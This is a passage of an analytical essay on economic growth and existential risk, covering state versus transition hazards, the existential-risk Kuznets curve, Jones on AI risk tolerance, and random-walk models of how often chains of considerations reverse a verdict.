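Dangers whose yearly probability doesn't depend on progress are an exception, because faster progress exposes humanity to them for fewer years. Christiano estimated that natural disasters and contact with aliens together have less than a 0.01% chance per year of being decisive. A commenter replied that this adds up to about 10% if progress has another thousand years to run. That is correct, but faster growth would remove only a small part of the risk. Making progress 1% faster would save ten years out of the thousand and avoid at most 0.1 percentage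 points of risk. Natural risks may also be far smaller than this. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that nature has less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year.

War is a much bigger danger that depends on how much time passes. Once nuclear weapons exist, there is some chance every year that somebody uses them. The urn model leaves this out because it assumes that a technology does its damage either when it is invented or never.

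### State risk and transition risk

A state risk is one that people face each year they spend at a given level of technology, such as the risk of nuclear war. A transition risk comes from developing something new, such as an AI that behaves unexpectedly as soon as it is switched on. The effect of faster growth depends largely on which kind of risk is bigger.

State risk is easier to calculate. Suppose the danger lasts until technology is 7.4 times as advanced as today, and the chance of catastrophe until then is 0.1% a year. Reaching that level takes 200 years at 1% growth, for a cumulative hazard of 0.2, and 100 years at 2% growth, for a cumulative hazard of 0.1. The probability of surviving a cumulative hazard X is e^−X, so doubling the growth rate cuts the risk from about 18% to 9.5%. In general, the cumulative state hazard is a/g, where g is the growth rate and a is the yearly hazard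 times the natural logarithm of the required increase in technology (here 0.001 × ln 7.4, or about 0.002).

The yearly risk need not be the same at every level. If the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one, faster growth raises the yearly risk at first, because people reach those levels sooner. But they also pass through them faster, so the total risk still falls. Someone living through the acceleration could see the risk rising each year and wrongly conclude that growth was reducing humanity's chances of survival.

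The effect of growth on total transition risk depends on how the yearly hazard changes with the growth rate, g. If the hazard is proportional to g, doubling growth doubles the hazard but halves the time people are exposed to it, so the total stays the same, as with the urn. But haste may make each step more dangerous, for example because people have less time to learn from one experiment before the next begins. If the yearly hazard rises with the square of g, doubling growth quadruples it over half the time, and the total doubles. The cumulative transition hazard is then c·g, where c measures how dangerous haste is.

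Adding the two gives

total hazard = a/g + c·g

The slope of the total is −a/g² + c, which is zero at g = √(a/c). The total falls as growth increases to that rate, then rises. With a = 0.002 and c = 5, the safest growth rate is 2%.

| Growth rate | State hazard | Transition hazard | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 35% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 22% |
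| 2% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 4% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 8% | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.425 | 35% |

This is a simplification with invented numbers. It assumes that growth is steady, that the danger ends at a known point, and that nobody responds to the danger.

The example's form does agree with the published theory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard depend on the speed of technological development raised to a power ζ. Adding up the hazard level by level, instead of year by year, lowers that power by one, because faster development means less time at each level. With steady growth at rate g, the total hazard is proportional to 1/g when ζ = 0, does not depend on g when ζ = 1, and is proportional to g when ζ = 2. The example adds the first and last of these, and an urn would add a constant, which does not change the safest growth rate.

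### The existential risk Kuznets curve

The example assumes that the danger ends. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* proposes a reason why it might end in reality. The paper found that existential risk could follow a Kuznets curve, an inverted U in which some harm, such as pollution, first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. Works in Progress' *Securing Posterity* argues that poor people have to concentrate on earning a living, while richer people care more about safety and spend more on it. A society that stops growing halfway along this curve stays at a high level of risk until something destroys it.

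Aschenbrenner found an exception in his first model. A catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy while returns to research diminish rapidly.

The 2024 paper with the economist Philip Trammell uses a simpler model. Technology A grows at a constant rate and sets the most that society could consume. A planner decides what fraction x of this people actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by banning risky ways of producing things. Consumption and the yearly hazard are

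C = A·x

hazard = δ̄·A^α·x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α describes how quickly danger rises with technology and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. The model deliberately assumes that technology by itself always makes the world more dangerous. It also assumes that β is greater than α, which means that a society could hold its consumption steady, devote all further growth to safety and see the hazard fall. If this is false, only consuming ever less can prevent a catastrophe, and the speed of growth makes no difference.

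The planner need not care much about the distant future. In the main example, she discounts future welfare by 2% a year. At first, people are so poor and value extra consumption so much that the best policy is to spend nothing on safety, and the hazard rises as technology advances. As people get richer, staying alive matters more to them relative to another dollar of consumption. Past a certain point, the planner spends a growing share of output on safety, and the hazard starts to fall.

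Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the value of a year of life approaches a ceiling while the value of a further percentage rise in consumption shrinks towards zero. The planner therefore tolerates less and less risk, and the yearly hazards have a finite sum, which gives civilization some chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so the sum grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

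Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current hazard of 0.1% a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and civilization's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, taking more than 170 years to halve, so most of the danger comes after the peak.

They then suppose that technology jumps ahead by ten years overnight. The jump removes the next ten years of hazard, about 0.011 in total, and raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. Faster growth therefore helps in the model, but a moderately successful safety program that reduced the hazard by a third for the next 25 years would help about as much as the ten-year jump.

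An acceleration that people see coming also helps by making the future more valuable, so it is worth giving up more today to protect it. Growth that is too slow can rule out survival. With these parameters, society would never become rich enough quickly enough if technology grew in proportion to the fourth power of time, but it would if technology grew in proportion to the sixth.

### The 2025 version

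A year later, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) restated the result in terms of the growth rate that minimizes risk. Stagnation is risky if dangerous technologies already exist, though earlier economic work weighing growth against risk mostly assumed it was perfectly safe. When such technologies exist, further development can lower risk indirectly, by bringing technological solutions sooner or by making a planner willing to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that at lower rates there is no conflict between consumption and survival.

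The new version also covers the simple example's combination of state risk and transition risk. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that it rises more than proportionally. The safest growth rate can then be finite, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk. The example's formula, √(a/c), is likewise positive whenever a is.

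The theorem that the safest growth rate is positive rules out stagnation as the safest course, but it does not show that the economy should grow faster than it does now. If the safest rate were 0.5% and the economy were growing at 3%, the theorem would hold and slower growth would still be safer. 2PM, a business blog, says the paper shows that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions, but that does not follow.

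If all risk is transitional, complete and permanent stagnation is the safest path, because a society that stops advancing avoids the risks that further advances would bring. It does not follow that slower growth is safer than faster growth, because a slower society still makes the same advances eventually.

A good policy response can also make acceleration less dangerous than in the simple example. In the 2024 paper, a brief acceleration with no policy response raises total transition risk whenever ζ is above 1. Once the planner has begun to reduce risk, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β = 2 and γ = 1.5. A hazard that rises with the square of speed would then no longer be a reason to slow down. But the result assumes that one sacrifice can make several experiments safer at once. This is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, which covers every laboratory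 in a city, but not for protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this part of the paper offers only limited lessons.

### If catastrophe is certain anyway

The model also supports an argument for faster growth that applies even if we have no idea whether growth is dangerous. *Book Review*, a forum post on Aschenbrenner's work, credits this argument to Trammell. The argument assumes that growth is more or less inevitable, and that it either always raises the yearly risk or always lowers it. If growth raises the risk, disaster comes eventually at any speed. If growth lowers the risk, faster growth means less danger. Speeding up growth therefore helps in the second case and does no harm in the first.

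On this argument, a catastrophe in 100 years is no worse than one in 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that when catastrophe is certain, growth can bring it sooner, so anyone who values the extra 9,900 years has a reason to slow down. Concern for the near future can also be a reason to slow down even when survival is possible. In slides for a talk, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they note that people who care mainly about the short term may want slower technology, because an acceleration can make the next few decades more dangerous. This reverses the common assumption that caution comes from concern for the distant future.

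### When policy fails

The Kuznets curve depends on governments responding sensibly to danger. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that rivalry between countries can prevent this. A country that fears conquest will spend on dangerous weapons however rich its citizens are. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3* adds that reducing existential risk is a global public good, so each country benefits from what others spend and has a reason to spend too little itself.

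These objections are serious, but they don't automatically reverse the conclusion. Even policy that is far from ideal can improve as people get richer, in which case faster growth brings the improvement sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh this benefit. The rivalry objection describes such a failure, because the fear of being conquered does not necessarily fade with wealth.

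In their own counterexample, safety improves on a fixed schedule. The hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast A grows. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

This is close to Yudkowsky's argument in mathematical form. He believed that safety research had to proceed in sequence and that more money could not speed it up much. If he is right, x depends on calendar time and technology does not, so faster growth raises the risk. The economists' optimistic result assumes that safety efforts keep up with wealth. Both conclusions can be correct under their own assumptions, which differ on how much safety an extra billion dollars buys.

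According to *Summary*, a forum digest of David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the present danger will pass, but objects that Aschenbrenner's original model blames consumption for risks that probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem, since danger in it rises with technology even when the share of output that people consume stays fixed. The newer model still assumes that giving up consumption to pay for safety measures reduces the danger. This is plausible for vaccines and early-warning systems, but less obvious for a technology that a small group could misuse cheaply, where no one may know which safety measures to pay for.

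### Growth that comes mostly from AI

The theorems about faster growth describe a case in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, but growth driven by AI might not speed everything up together. If AI makes new pathogens easier to design long before it makes vaccines faster to test and distribute, we can infer little about the change in risk from the average growth rate.

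Very fast growth would also put the economy on a different part of the curve. In the simple example, 20% growth lowers the state hazard to 0.01 and raises the transition hazard to 1, which gives a 64% chance of catastrophe. The formula isn't reliable that far from the growth rates people have experienced, but it shows why someone might welcome an increase from 1% to 2% and fear one from 2% to 20% without contradiction.

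A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that the case for faster growth fails if advanced AI makes the peak of the risk curve very high. If all the risk is state risk, a higher peak strengthens that case, because passing through it quickly avoids more danger. The commenter's worry makes sense if extra years would let people lower the peak before they reach it, which again requires safety work to progress at a pace that doesn't depend on growth.

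AI could also prevent the response to danger that the Kuznets curve relies on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a scenario in which a powerful AI's values are fixed before anyone realizes that rising consumption increases the risk. The AI might then underestimate the danger and never take the safety measures that a richer human society would have chosen, even though growth would still provide the money for them.

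### Jones on what risk is worth taking

Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the growth rate that makes humanity safest, while Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much danger people should accept in return for what AI offers. He lists that paper and another of his on the subject, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

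*AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, summarizes its answer as caution, because even infinite wealth might not be worth the risk of extinction. This depends on γ, the same parameter that drives the Kuznets curve. Suppose γ is 2 and people value a year of life at four times their yearly consumption, the figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present. Infinite wealth would then make each year of life only 25% better, so a person should refuse any gamble for it with more than a 20% chance of death. If γ is 1, the benefits of wealth have no upper limit, and enough wealth would justify almost any risk.

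Jones makes an exception if AI would help people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Someone who expected AI to double their remaining life could accept up to a 50% chance of death, even if AI brought them no extra income. Bostrom reasons similarly in his model of people alive now.

Jones's 2024 model treats AI risk as purely transitional, with ζ = 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that in this case, how fast people reach a given level of technology doesn't affect total risk. Total risk depends on where they stop, and with γ above 1 it is best to stop somewhere. This is why Jones finds a conflict between growth and safety where Trammell and Aschenbrenner often find none. Jones is right to weigh growth against safety if stopping is safe. But if war or engineered pandemics threaten those who stop, his model leaves out that risk.

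Jones's 2025 paper is about spending to reduce risk, which can work at any growth rate. He compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when people in effect spent about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least as large, the same willingness to pay would justify spending at least as much to reduce it. In the simple formula, such spending lowers a or c without changing g.

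### From a ladder to a sum

Most of the arguments on this ladder correspond to a part of the formula. Christiano's point about war corresponds to a/g, the urn adds a constant, and Yudkowsky's worry that safety work cannot keep up corresponds roughly to c·g. The Kuznets curve makes a and c depend on wealth. Jones asks how to weigh the benefits of faster growth against the danger when growth already exceeds the safest rate.

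When state risk and transition risk are terms in one sum, learning about transition risk adds a number to the total without refuting what someone believed about state risk. The total is the same whichever argument they heard first. The formula includes both effects at every growth rate and only their sizes change with the rate, whereas each argument on the ladder seemed to show that growth was good or that it was bad.

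Which effect is larger depends on the current growth rate. With a = 0.002 and c = 5, raising growth from 1% to 1.1% cuts the state hazard by 0.018 and adds 0.005 of transition hazard, so it makes the world safer. Raising it from 4% to 4.1% adds the same 0.005 but cuts the state hazard by only 0.001, so it makes the world more dangerous. Two people could agree on every argument and on the values of a and c, yet give opposite answers because one is thinking of an ordinary economy and the other of one transformed by AI.

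Nobody knows these numbers well, and c is especially hard to estimate because it depends on technologies that do not exist yet. If c is 50 instead of 5, the safest growth rate is about 0.6%, and an economy growing at 2% should slow down. If c is 0.5, the safest rate is about 6%, and the same economy should speed up. A model of this kind can identify what people would have to measure to choose between these conclusions, but it cannot supply the measurements.

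## Adding up considerations as a random walk

The formula for growth and risk has two terms, and anyone who could measure both would have an answer. On most questions, new considerations keep turning up. A simple model of this lets each one add a random amount to the estimated value of an action, positive if it favors acting and negative if it counts against. If Xₖ is the amount that the kth consideration adds, the total after n of them is

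Sₙ = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ

and its sign is the current verdict. Mathematicians call such a running total a random walk. The verdict flips whenever the total crosses zero.

The model assumes that the amounts are independent, that each is as likely to be positive as negative, and that they simply add up. Real ladders break all of these assumptions to some extent.

### How well the assumptions fit

Independence fails when one rung depends on another. In Bostrom's voting ladder, the seventh rung makes no sense without the first six, and the eighth makes no sense without the seventh. On the hardware ladder, three of the arguments use the same estimate of the safety gained from a year of delay, so changing that estimate changes all three.

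Symmetry is doubtful because of how people search for considerations. They usually notice a proposal's advantages first, then look for objections. Early considerations therefore tend to be favorable and the next few unfavorable, regardless of the proposal's merit.

Considerations add up in the growth formula, where the total hazard is the sum of state hazard and transition hazard. They don't add up in the voting example, because the voter's accuracy multiplies the value of the vote and can make it negative. They also don't add up for Bostrom's hiker, who discovers that the compass magnet is loose. This discovery cancels the earlier calculations and adds nothing of its own.

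A rung that multiplies the total by a negative number reverses the verdict however large the total is, whereas a large total is hard to reverse by addition. If the total starts at 8 and each rung multiplies it by −½, the totals run 8, −4, 2, −1 and so on. The verdict keeps flipping forever, but the amount at stake soon becomes negligible.

Even where the assumptions fail, the model is a useful baseline, because it gives the number of reversals to expect from chance alone.

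### Steps of equal size

In the simplest version, each consideration adds +1 or −1 to a running total, as if decided by a fair coin flip. *Simple Random Walk* (Border, 2021) proves that the total is certain to return to zero infinitely often. After each return it is equally likely to go either way, so the verdict keeps changing forever. Most waits between returns are short, but a few are so long that the average wait is infinite.

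The reversals therefore become rarer over time. Feller (1957) shows in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications* that their number grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, so a hundred times as many tosses produce only ten times as many reversals. For an odd number of tosses, the chance of exactly r reversals is twice the chance that the total ends at 2r + 1. Totals close to zero are the most likely, so the most likely number of reversals is always zero, and larger numbers are progressively less likely. In 99 tosses, the chance of no reversals is 16%, of one reversal 15%, and of ten less than 2%. In nine tosses, about the length of Bostrom's ladders, the chance of no reversals is 49%.

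Feller illustrates this with a computer simulation of 10,000 tosses in which the lead changed 78 times. He then read the same tosses backwards, which gives an equally legitimate random walk, and the lead changed only 8 times, with one side ahead for 9,930 of the 10,000 steps. Even the trained statisticians Feller asked expected well over 78 changes, and none of them thought 8 was possible. But the chance of 8 or fewer changes is above 14%, which is higher than the roughly 12% chance of more than 78.

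The two records contain the same tosses and end at the same total. If the tosses were arguments, two people who heard them in opposite orders would fully agree at the end, one after changing sides 78 times and the other after 8. The number of times someone has changed sides is therefore a poor guide to how evenly the arguments balance.

A long period without reversals is also weak evidence that a question is settled. Border shows that, however long the walk, there is an even chance that the total never touched zero in the second half of it. By Feller's arc sine law, the chance that the last tie came within the first fraction x of a long walk is about

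(2/π) × arcsin √x

which is about 20% for x = 0.1. Someone who has weighed a hundred equally strong arguments, and has not changed sides since the tenth, has had an experience that pure chance produces about one time in five.

### Steps that vary in size

Real considerations are not all equally strong. A more realistic version draws each step from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centered on zero and with the same spread every time. After k steps, the spread of the total is √k times that of a single step, so the next step has more and more to overcome. The chance that it reverses the verdict is

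arctan(1/√k) ÷ π

Dividing the current total and the next step each by its own standard deviation gives the coordinates of a point on a plane. Every direction from the center is equally likely. The verdict flips if the point falls in either of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(1/√k), so the probability of a flip is arctan(1/√k)/π.

The second consideration thus has a 25% chance of reversing the first. The chance falls to 20% for the third, about 15% for the fifth, 10% for the tenth and 3% for the hundredth. Adding up these chances gives an average of 1.3 reversals in the first ten considerations and 5.7 in the first hundred.

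Some results do not require the steps to follow a bell curve. In *Changes of Sign of Sums of Random Variables*, Erdos and Hunt (1953) studied independent steps from any single distribution that is symmetric and continuous, which rules out exact ties. They proved that the reversals never stop, and found that the verdict after 2k steps differs from the verdict after k steps with probability exactly one quarter. This is because the later k steps have an even chance of adding up to the opposite sign and, independently, an even chance of outweighing the earlier k. Someone halfway through a list of comparable considerations therefore has a one in four chance of finishing on the other side.

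### Ladders that reverse at every rung

Bostrom's voting ladder has nine reversals in ten steps. A random walk with normally distributed steps of constant spread would average 1.3. The chance that such a walk reverses at both the second and third steps is only about 7%, and the chance of nine reversals in a row is roughly 1 in 100,000. If every step is exactly +1 or −1, two consecutive steps cannot both reverse the verdict, because the total has to land on zero before it changes sign.

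Such a ladder may occur because the steps grow, so that each new consideration outweighs all the earlier ones combined. This explains short ladders better than long ones. A reversal requires the new consideration to point against the current verdict, and in a symmetric model the chance of that is one half, however large the steps are. The chance of two reversals in a row is therefore at most 25%, and the chance of nine in a row is at most 1 in 512.

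Deliberately searching for objections removes that limit. If every new consideration opposes the current verdict, the chance of two reversals at the start rises from 7% to 28%, with no change in the size of the steps. If the steps also grow fast enough, the verdict reverses every time. Searching this way is good practice, but it makes reversals common even when the considerations are unremarkable.

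People may also overreact to the latest argument they heard. If someone gives each new argument three times its proper weight, then weighs it correctly once the next one arrives, the fifth consideration has a 34% chance of reversing the verdict instead of 15%. Bostrom advises changing one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to require, since anyone who has met several such arguments should expect more.

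The most ordinary explanation for a ladder's many reversals may be selective reporting, since a ladder omits every consideration that left the verdict unchanged. In a random walk with normally distributed steps of constant spread, it takes about 230 considerations to produce nine reversals on average, so a ladder with nine reversals could omit more than 200 considerations. Bostrom composed the voting ladder as an illustration, so its nine reversals are not evidence about how often real deliberation reverses.

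### Shrinking steps

If later considerations are smaller than earlier ones, the total may settle, depending on how quickly they shrink. By a theorem of Kolmogorov and Khinchin, the running total converges with probability 1 if the steps are independent and average zero, and their variances (here, their average squared sizes) have a finite sum.

*Rademacher Series* (2020) proves this for steps of fixed sizes and random signs. The limit has an average of zero and a variance equal to the sum of the squared sizes. If the kth consideration has size 1/k, the squared sizes are 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on, which add up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total converges. *Random Harmonic Series* (2016) gives the standard deviation of its limit as about 1.28.

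If the kth consideration instead has size 1/√k, the squared sizes are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their sum grows without limit. *Random Harmonic Series* notes that the running total of the considerations diverges. It keeps crossing zero, even though the steps shrink towards zero.

When the total does converge, the reversals end unless the limit is exactly zero. If the limit is 0.2, for example, the total eventually stays between 0.1 and 0.3 and cannot change sign again. If the limit is a continuous random variable, it has probability zero of equaling any particular value, including zero. For sizes of 1/k, the limit is continuous because it has a probability density, as the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Random Harmonic Series* explains.

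With these sizes, the verdict cannot reverse before the fourth consideration, and it reverses there only if the second, third and fourth all oppose the first, since ½ + ⅓ + ¼ is slightly more than 1. If each consideration is instead half the size of the one before, all the later ones together cannot outweigh the first, so the verdict never changes.

Even when the total converges, the reversals can continue for arbitrarily long. If the steps are normally distributed with a spread that shrinks as 1/k, the number of reversals is certain to be finite, but its average is infinite. In a few cases the limit is extremely close to zero, and the total crosses zero a huge number of times before it settles. Mistakes matter least in these cases, because an action with a value so close to zero does little good or harm.

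The reader of Bostrom's talk suggested watching whether the corrections are shrinking. That is a good sign, but these results show that it doesn't guarantee the reversals will end. If the sizes shrink as 1/√k, the hundredth correction is a tenth the size of the first, yet the reversals never stop. The difference between this case and one where the reversals end may matter less in practice than in theory. With normally distributed steps, the hundredth consideration has about a 1.4% chance of reversing the verdict if the spread shrinks as 1/√k, and about 0.2% if it shrinks as 1/k. Both chances are small for someone who will never consider a thousand arguments.

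### Growing steps and heavy tails

If the sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each consideration is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the latest one always determines the verdict and the chance of a reversal stays at one half. With normally distributed steps whose spread doubles each time, the chance settles at one third. The chance levels off above zero only if the growth is exponential. If the spread grows in proportion to k, the chance of a reversal still falls, from 24% at the fifth consideration to between 5% and 6% at the hundredth.

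Some considerations that Bostrom lists as possibly crucial suggest how steps could grow this quickly. If insects are sentient, a policy's effect on them might outweigh its effect on people, because there are so many of them. The same might be true of processes inside AI systems if they have moral status, and these might become even more numerous. Each idea enlarges the population that counts, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, so that effects on the smaller population barely change the total.

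Late considerations can also be overwhelming even if steps don't tend to get larger over time. This happens when the distribution of step sizes has heavy tails, meaning that extremely large steps are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Erdos and Hunt gave an extreme example in which each step has size exp(exp(1/u)), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Half of the steps are larger than about 1,600, and one in ten has more than 9,500 digits. After many steps, the largest one almost always outweighs all the others combined.

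Heavy tails make reversals less frequent. If the tails are so heavy that the largest consideration outweighs all the others combined, the nth consideration can reverse the verdict only if it is the largest so far, which has a chance of 1/n, and points the other way, which has a chance of one half. The chance of a reversal is therefore about 1/(2n), or 10% at the fifth consideration, compared with 15% for normal steps. Siegmund-Schultze and von Weizsäcker prove in *Level Crossing Probabilities I* that 1/(2n) is the lowest possible chance if the steps are independent, share one symmetric distribution and are never exactly zero. They also prove that under these conditions the chance falls at least as fast as 1/√n, which is the rate for normal steps.

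A subject with heavy tails would therefore seem settled most of the time. One enormous consideration fixes the verdict, and many small corrections follow. Someone watching these corrections would conclude that little remained to discover, until another enormous consideration arrived. The first hundred considerations would contain only about two reversals on average, but each would make the earlier reasoning almost irrelevant.

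### Drift

So far, every consideration has been equally likely to favor or oppose the action. If the action really does more good than harm, the considerations may lean in its favor, which mathematicians call drift. If there is any constant drift and the steps otherwise keep the same distribution, the reversals almost surely end, because the drift adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number.

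Suppose each consideration adds +1 with probability p, where p is above one half, and −1 otherwise. Border shows that if the total now stands at m, its chance of ever returning to zero is

((1 − p)/p)^m

When p is 0.6, a lead of five has a 13% chance of disappearing, and a lead of ten less than 2%. When p is 0.51, a lead of ten has a 67% chance of disappearing, and even a lead of 50 has a 14% chance. Starting from zero, the verdict eventually stops reversing, after an average of two reversals when p is 0.6 and about 25 when p is 0.51.

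The textbook chapter *Random Walks* checks this kind of formula by simulation. With p = 0.3, the walk drifts downward, and the formula gives an 18% chance that it ever climbs to +2. Of 100 simulated walks, 19 reached +2. So a walk can spend time on the wrong side of zero even when the drift is strong.

When steps vary in size, the number of considerations needed for the total to be reliably on the right side depends on the ratio of the drift to the spread of a single step. If the drift is one tenth of the spread, the total has an 84% chance of being on the right side after 100 considerations and a 98% chance after 400. Halving the drift quadruples the number of considerations needed to reach the same chances. Evaluators will therefore keep changing sides for a long time when an action's small net effect is made up of large effects in both directions.

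A drift may also come from the reasoner. Someone who finds favorable arguments more easily than unfavorable ones will see the total climb and eventually stop changing sides, even if the action is harmful. When the reversals end, we learn that the arguments this person finds lean one way, but not whether the facts do. Either kind of lean is hard to detect from a short ladder. With p = 0.51, the accumulated lean becomes as large as the ordinary random variation only after 2,500 considerations.

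### The choice of step sizes

The table compares five versions of the model without drift. Except in the row for heavy tails, the steps are normal.

| Steps | Chance that the 5th reverses the verdict | Chance that the 100th does | Average reversals in the first 10 | Average reversals in the first 100 | Do reversals end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant spread | 15% | 3.2% | 1.3 | 5.7 | No |
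| Extremely heavy tails | 10% | 0.5% | 1.0 | 2.1 | No |
| Spread shrinks as 1/√k | 10% | 1.4% | 0.9 | 3.0 | No |
| Spread shrinks as 1/k | 5% | 0.2% | 0.5 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Spread doubles each time | 33% | 33% | 3.0 | 33 | No |

The model converges if its steps are assumed to shrink quickly enough; otherwise, the reversals never end. It provides no evidence about which assumption is true of nanotechnology, computing hardware or anything else, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

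Counting reversals is a poor substitute for that evidence. In four of the five cases, the first ten considerations produce between 0.5 and 1.3 reversals on average, and individual runs vary so much that one reversal in ten steps would be unremarkable in any of these four. A longer record would help to separate the cases, but it could never prove that the reversals end, because whether a sum converges depends entirely on the terms still to come.

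The sizes of past corrections are more informative, especially if people recorded their estimates before and after each one, but they can still mislead if their distribution has heavy tails. It would also help to know whether people tend to find the largest considerations first, since that would make the steps shrink.

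## What an estimate is worth after a few rungs, and when to stop

People usually have to act before they know whether the reversals will end. Someone who has considered three rungs has an estimate of what an action is worth, and therefore a verdict, but may suspect that there are more rungs. The random-walk model gives the chance that the verdict will still hold after those rungs. A formula from decision analysis gives an upper limit on what finding the next one is worth.

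### How likely the sign is to last

Suppose again that considerations are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero. The final total is the sum of the part already considered, which has spread a, and the part still to come, which has spread b. The sign changes only if the second part points the other way and is larger. The geometry that gave the chance of a reversal at a single step applies here too, and puts the chance of a different final sign at arctan(b/a)/π. The variances of independent considerations add up, so the chance that the present sign is also the final one is

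½ + arcsin(√(variance so far ÷ total variance)) ÷ π

Halfway through a list of similar considerations, the ratio is one half and the chance is 75%, which agrees with Erdős and Hunt's result.

After three rungs, the chance that the present sign is final depends mostly on the spread of the later rungs. If there are six rungs and the spread doubles each time, the first three contribute only 21 of the 1,365 units of variance, and the chance is about 54%. It is 63% for twenty rungs of equal spread, 86% if the spread shrinks as 1/k without end, and 96% if it halves each time. Someone who gave these four cases equal credence would be about 75% confident that the sign is final. With twenty rungs of equal spread, the chance doesn't reach 90% until the nineteenth.

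These figures are averages over large and small totals. Anyone who knows the present total can be more exact, because the part still to come has an average of zero and a spread of b. The chance that the sign lasts is then

Φ(size of the present total ÷ b)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It is 50% at x = 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. In the table, a small total is a quarter of the usual spread after three rungs, and a large total is twice that spread.

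| Steps | Share of variance in the first three rungs | Average chance that the sign lasts | With a small total | With a large total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread doubles, six rungs | 1.5% | 54% | 51% | 60% |
| Equal spread, twenty rungs | 15% | 63% | 54% | 80% |
| Spread shrinks as 1/k, no end | 83% | 86% | 71% | Over 99% |
| Spread halves, no end | 98% | 96% | 98% | Over 99% |

The average in the last row is below the figure for a small total because it includes totals that are even closer to zero. In the first row, even an unusually strong verdict is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

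### A doubtful sign and a good estimate

An estimate can be useful even when its sign is this doubtful. Suppose the total is +10 after three rungs of the doubling ladder. The remaining rungs have a spread of about 37, so the final total has only a 61% chance of being positive. But those rungs average zero, so the final total is still 10 on average. If someone has to choose now, and doing nothing is worth zero, acting is better by 10 on average, even though there is a 39% chance that a complete analysis would show it to be worse.

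This assumes that the estimate already allows for what is missing. If a project's supporters began by listing its benefits, the considerations they have not reached probably lean against it. If the listed considerations total +10 and the missing ones are expected to total −12, the best estimate is −2, and the verdict should be negative even though nobody has yet found the objections. Some philosophers deny that a single best estimate exists when the missing considerations are obscure enough, but where one does exist, uncertainty about whether the true value is positive or negative is not a reason to ignore it.

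Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, recommends reporting both an estimate and how much it would probably change with more work. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan within the year. Someone who made this estimate quickly might round it to 10% to avoid seeming overconfident, but rounding puts an error of one sixth into every later calculation. Lewis would keep the 12% and add that five more hours of work would probably move it by six percentage points.

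If a decision to fund famine prevention depends on whether the figure is 10% or 12%, the figure deserves more study. If there is no time for that, or if study doesn't help, Lewis argues that the unrounded guess is still a slightly better basis for the decision than a rounded one. The same applies to an estimate near zero on a deliberation ladder.

### Why a new argument should count for less than it seems

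Bostrom advises changing an estimate less than a striking argument seems to require, because such arguments keep turning up. That reason is not quite enough, because if future arguments are as likely to point one way as the other, they make the sign less certain but leave the estimate where it is. A smaller change is justified if striking arguments tend to weaken on inspection or to prompt replies that partly cancel them. Both seem likely, and both mean that the first impression overstates the eventual effect.

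The usual correction, called shrinkage, treats the apparent size of an effect as an imperfect measurement. It starts from a prior guess, made before looking at the particular case, and moves only part of the way towards the measurement:

corrected value = prior guess + α × (apparent value − prior guess)

α = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

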